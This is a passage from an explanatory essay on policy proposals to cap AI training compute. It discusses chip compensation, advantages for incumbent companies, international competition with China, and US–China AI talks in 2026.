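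The laws have limited force. A state law can't stop Congress from passing a national cap, and the state's legislature could later repeal the law or make an exception to it. The word "lawful" also limits the laws, because a new law could make large training runs unlawful.

The US Constitution gives chip owners stronger protection, because the government would have to pay fair compensation if it seized their chips for public use. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be worth more than $600 billion. This figure is rough because the chips differ in price and age, and many are outside the United States. Scher and colleagues would avoid most of the expense by letting owners keep their chips under supervision.

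### Whether caps favour incumbents

Another objection is that caps would protect the companies already in the lead, though this depends on the design. An equal hardware cap would hurt the largest companies most, because they would have to give up the most chips. A ban on new large training runs could help them, because they could keep selling models that no competitor would be allowed to match. Open models would reduce this advantage only to the extent that they were nearly as good as the leaders' own.

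Monitoring could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and inspections. *The Closing Window* recommends limits on direct chip sales to small buyers, who would be encouraged to rent from cloud companies instead. This would keep the hardware in fewer places, where governments could track it more easily. But it would bring more business to companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and small laboratories would depend on those companies for access to chips and on the prices they set.

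The incumbents would still lose a lot from a ban on new training, because they have invested heavily in the expectation that they can keep training better models. They would probably prefer no cap, but if one were inevitable, they would have good reason to prefer this ban to an equal limit on everyone's hardware. A government could reduce their advantage by requiring cloud companies to serve rivals on fair terms, or by letting small laboratories use unmonitored clusters, as the treaty does.

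### Rivals abroad

Many critics think a cap would let other countries overtake whoever adopted it. Scher and colleagues largely agree. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose using export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join and, as a last resort, disrupting forbidden projects.

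*America First* questions whether the United States needs to wait for an agreement. It argues that no other country can produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead. This could justify a short delay, but not stopping for several years, because a competitor that is months behind will eventually catch up.

Chinese developers may also be better prepared for tight limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as very inventive despite having much less compute. It also says that China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and that these haven't dramatically slowed innovation. These regulations weaken the claim that China would never restrict its own companies, though registering models at home is very different from letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

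*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the international problem as the hardest part of any slowdown. It says there is some hope because the concentrated chip supply chain gives governments leverage, and political attitudes could change quickly as AI transforms the world. The US–Soviet inspections under START are a precedent for cooperation between rivals, although *The Closing Window* says world leaders are unlikely to accept similar checks on AI today.

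The United States and China began talking in autumn 2026. Before their September summit, the Center for American Progress urged them to use it to create more time for AI safety work. Afterwards, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

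Neither statement commits anyone to a limit on training or chips. American policy still tries to restrict China's access to computing power while letting American companies expand. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the United States to give up that advantage, a drawback they acknowledge. China would have to give up its chance to overtake the United States and allow inspectors to look for hidden chips. For now, the incident channel is a more realistic first step, because it lets each side share information without giving up any hardware.
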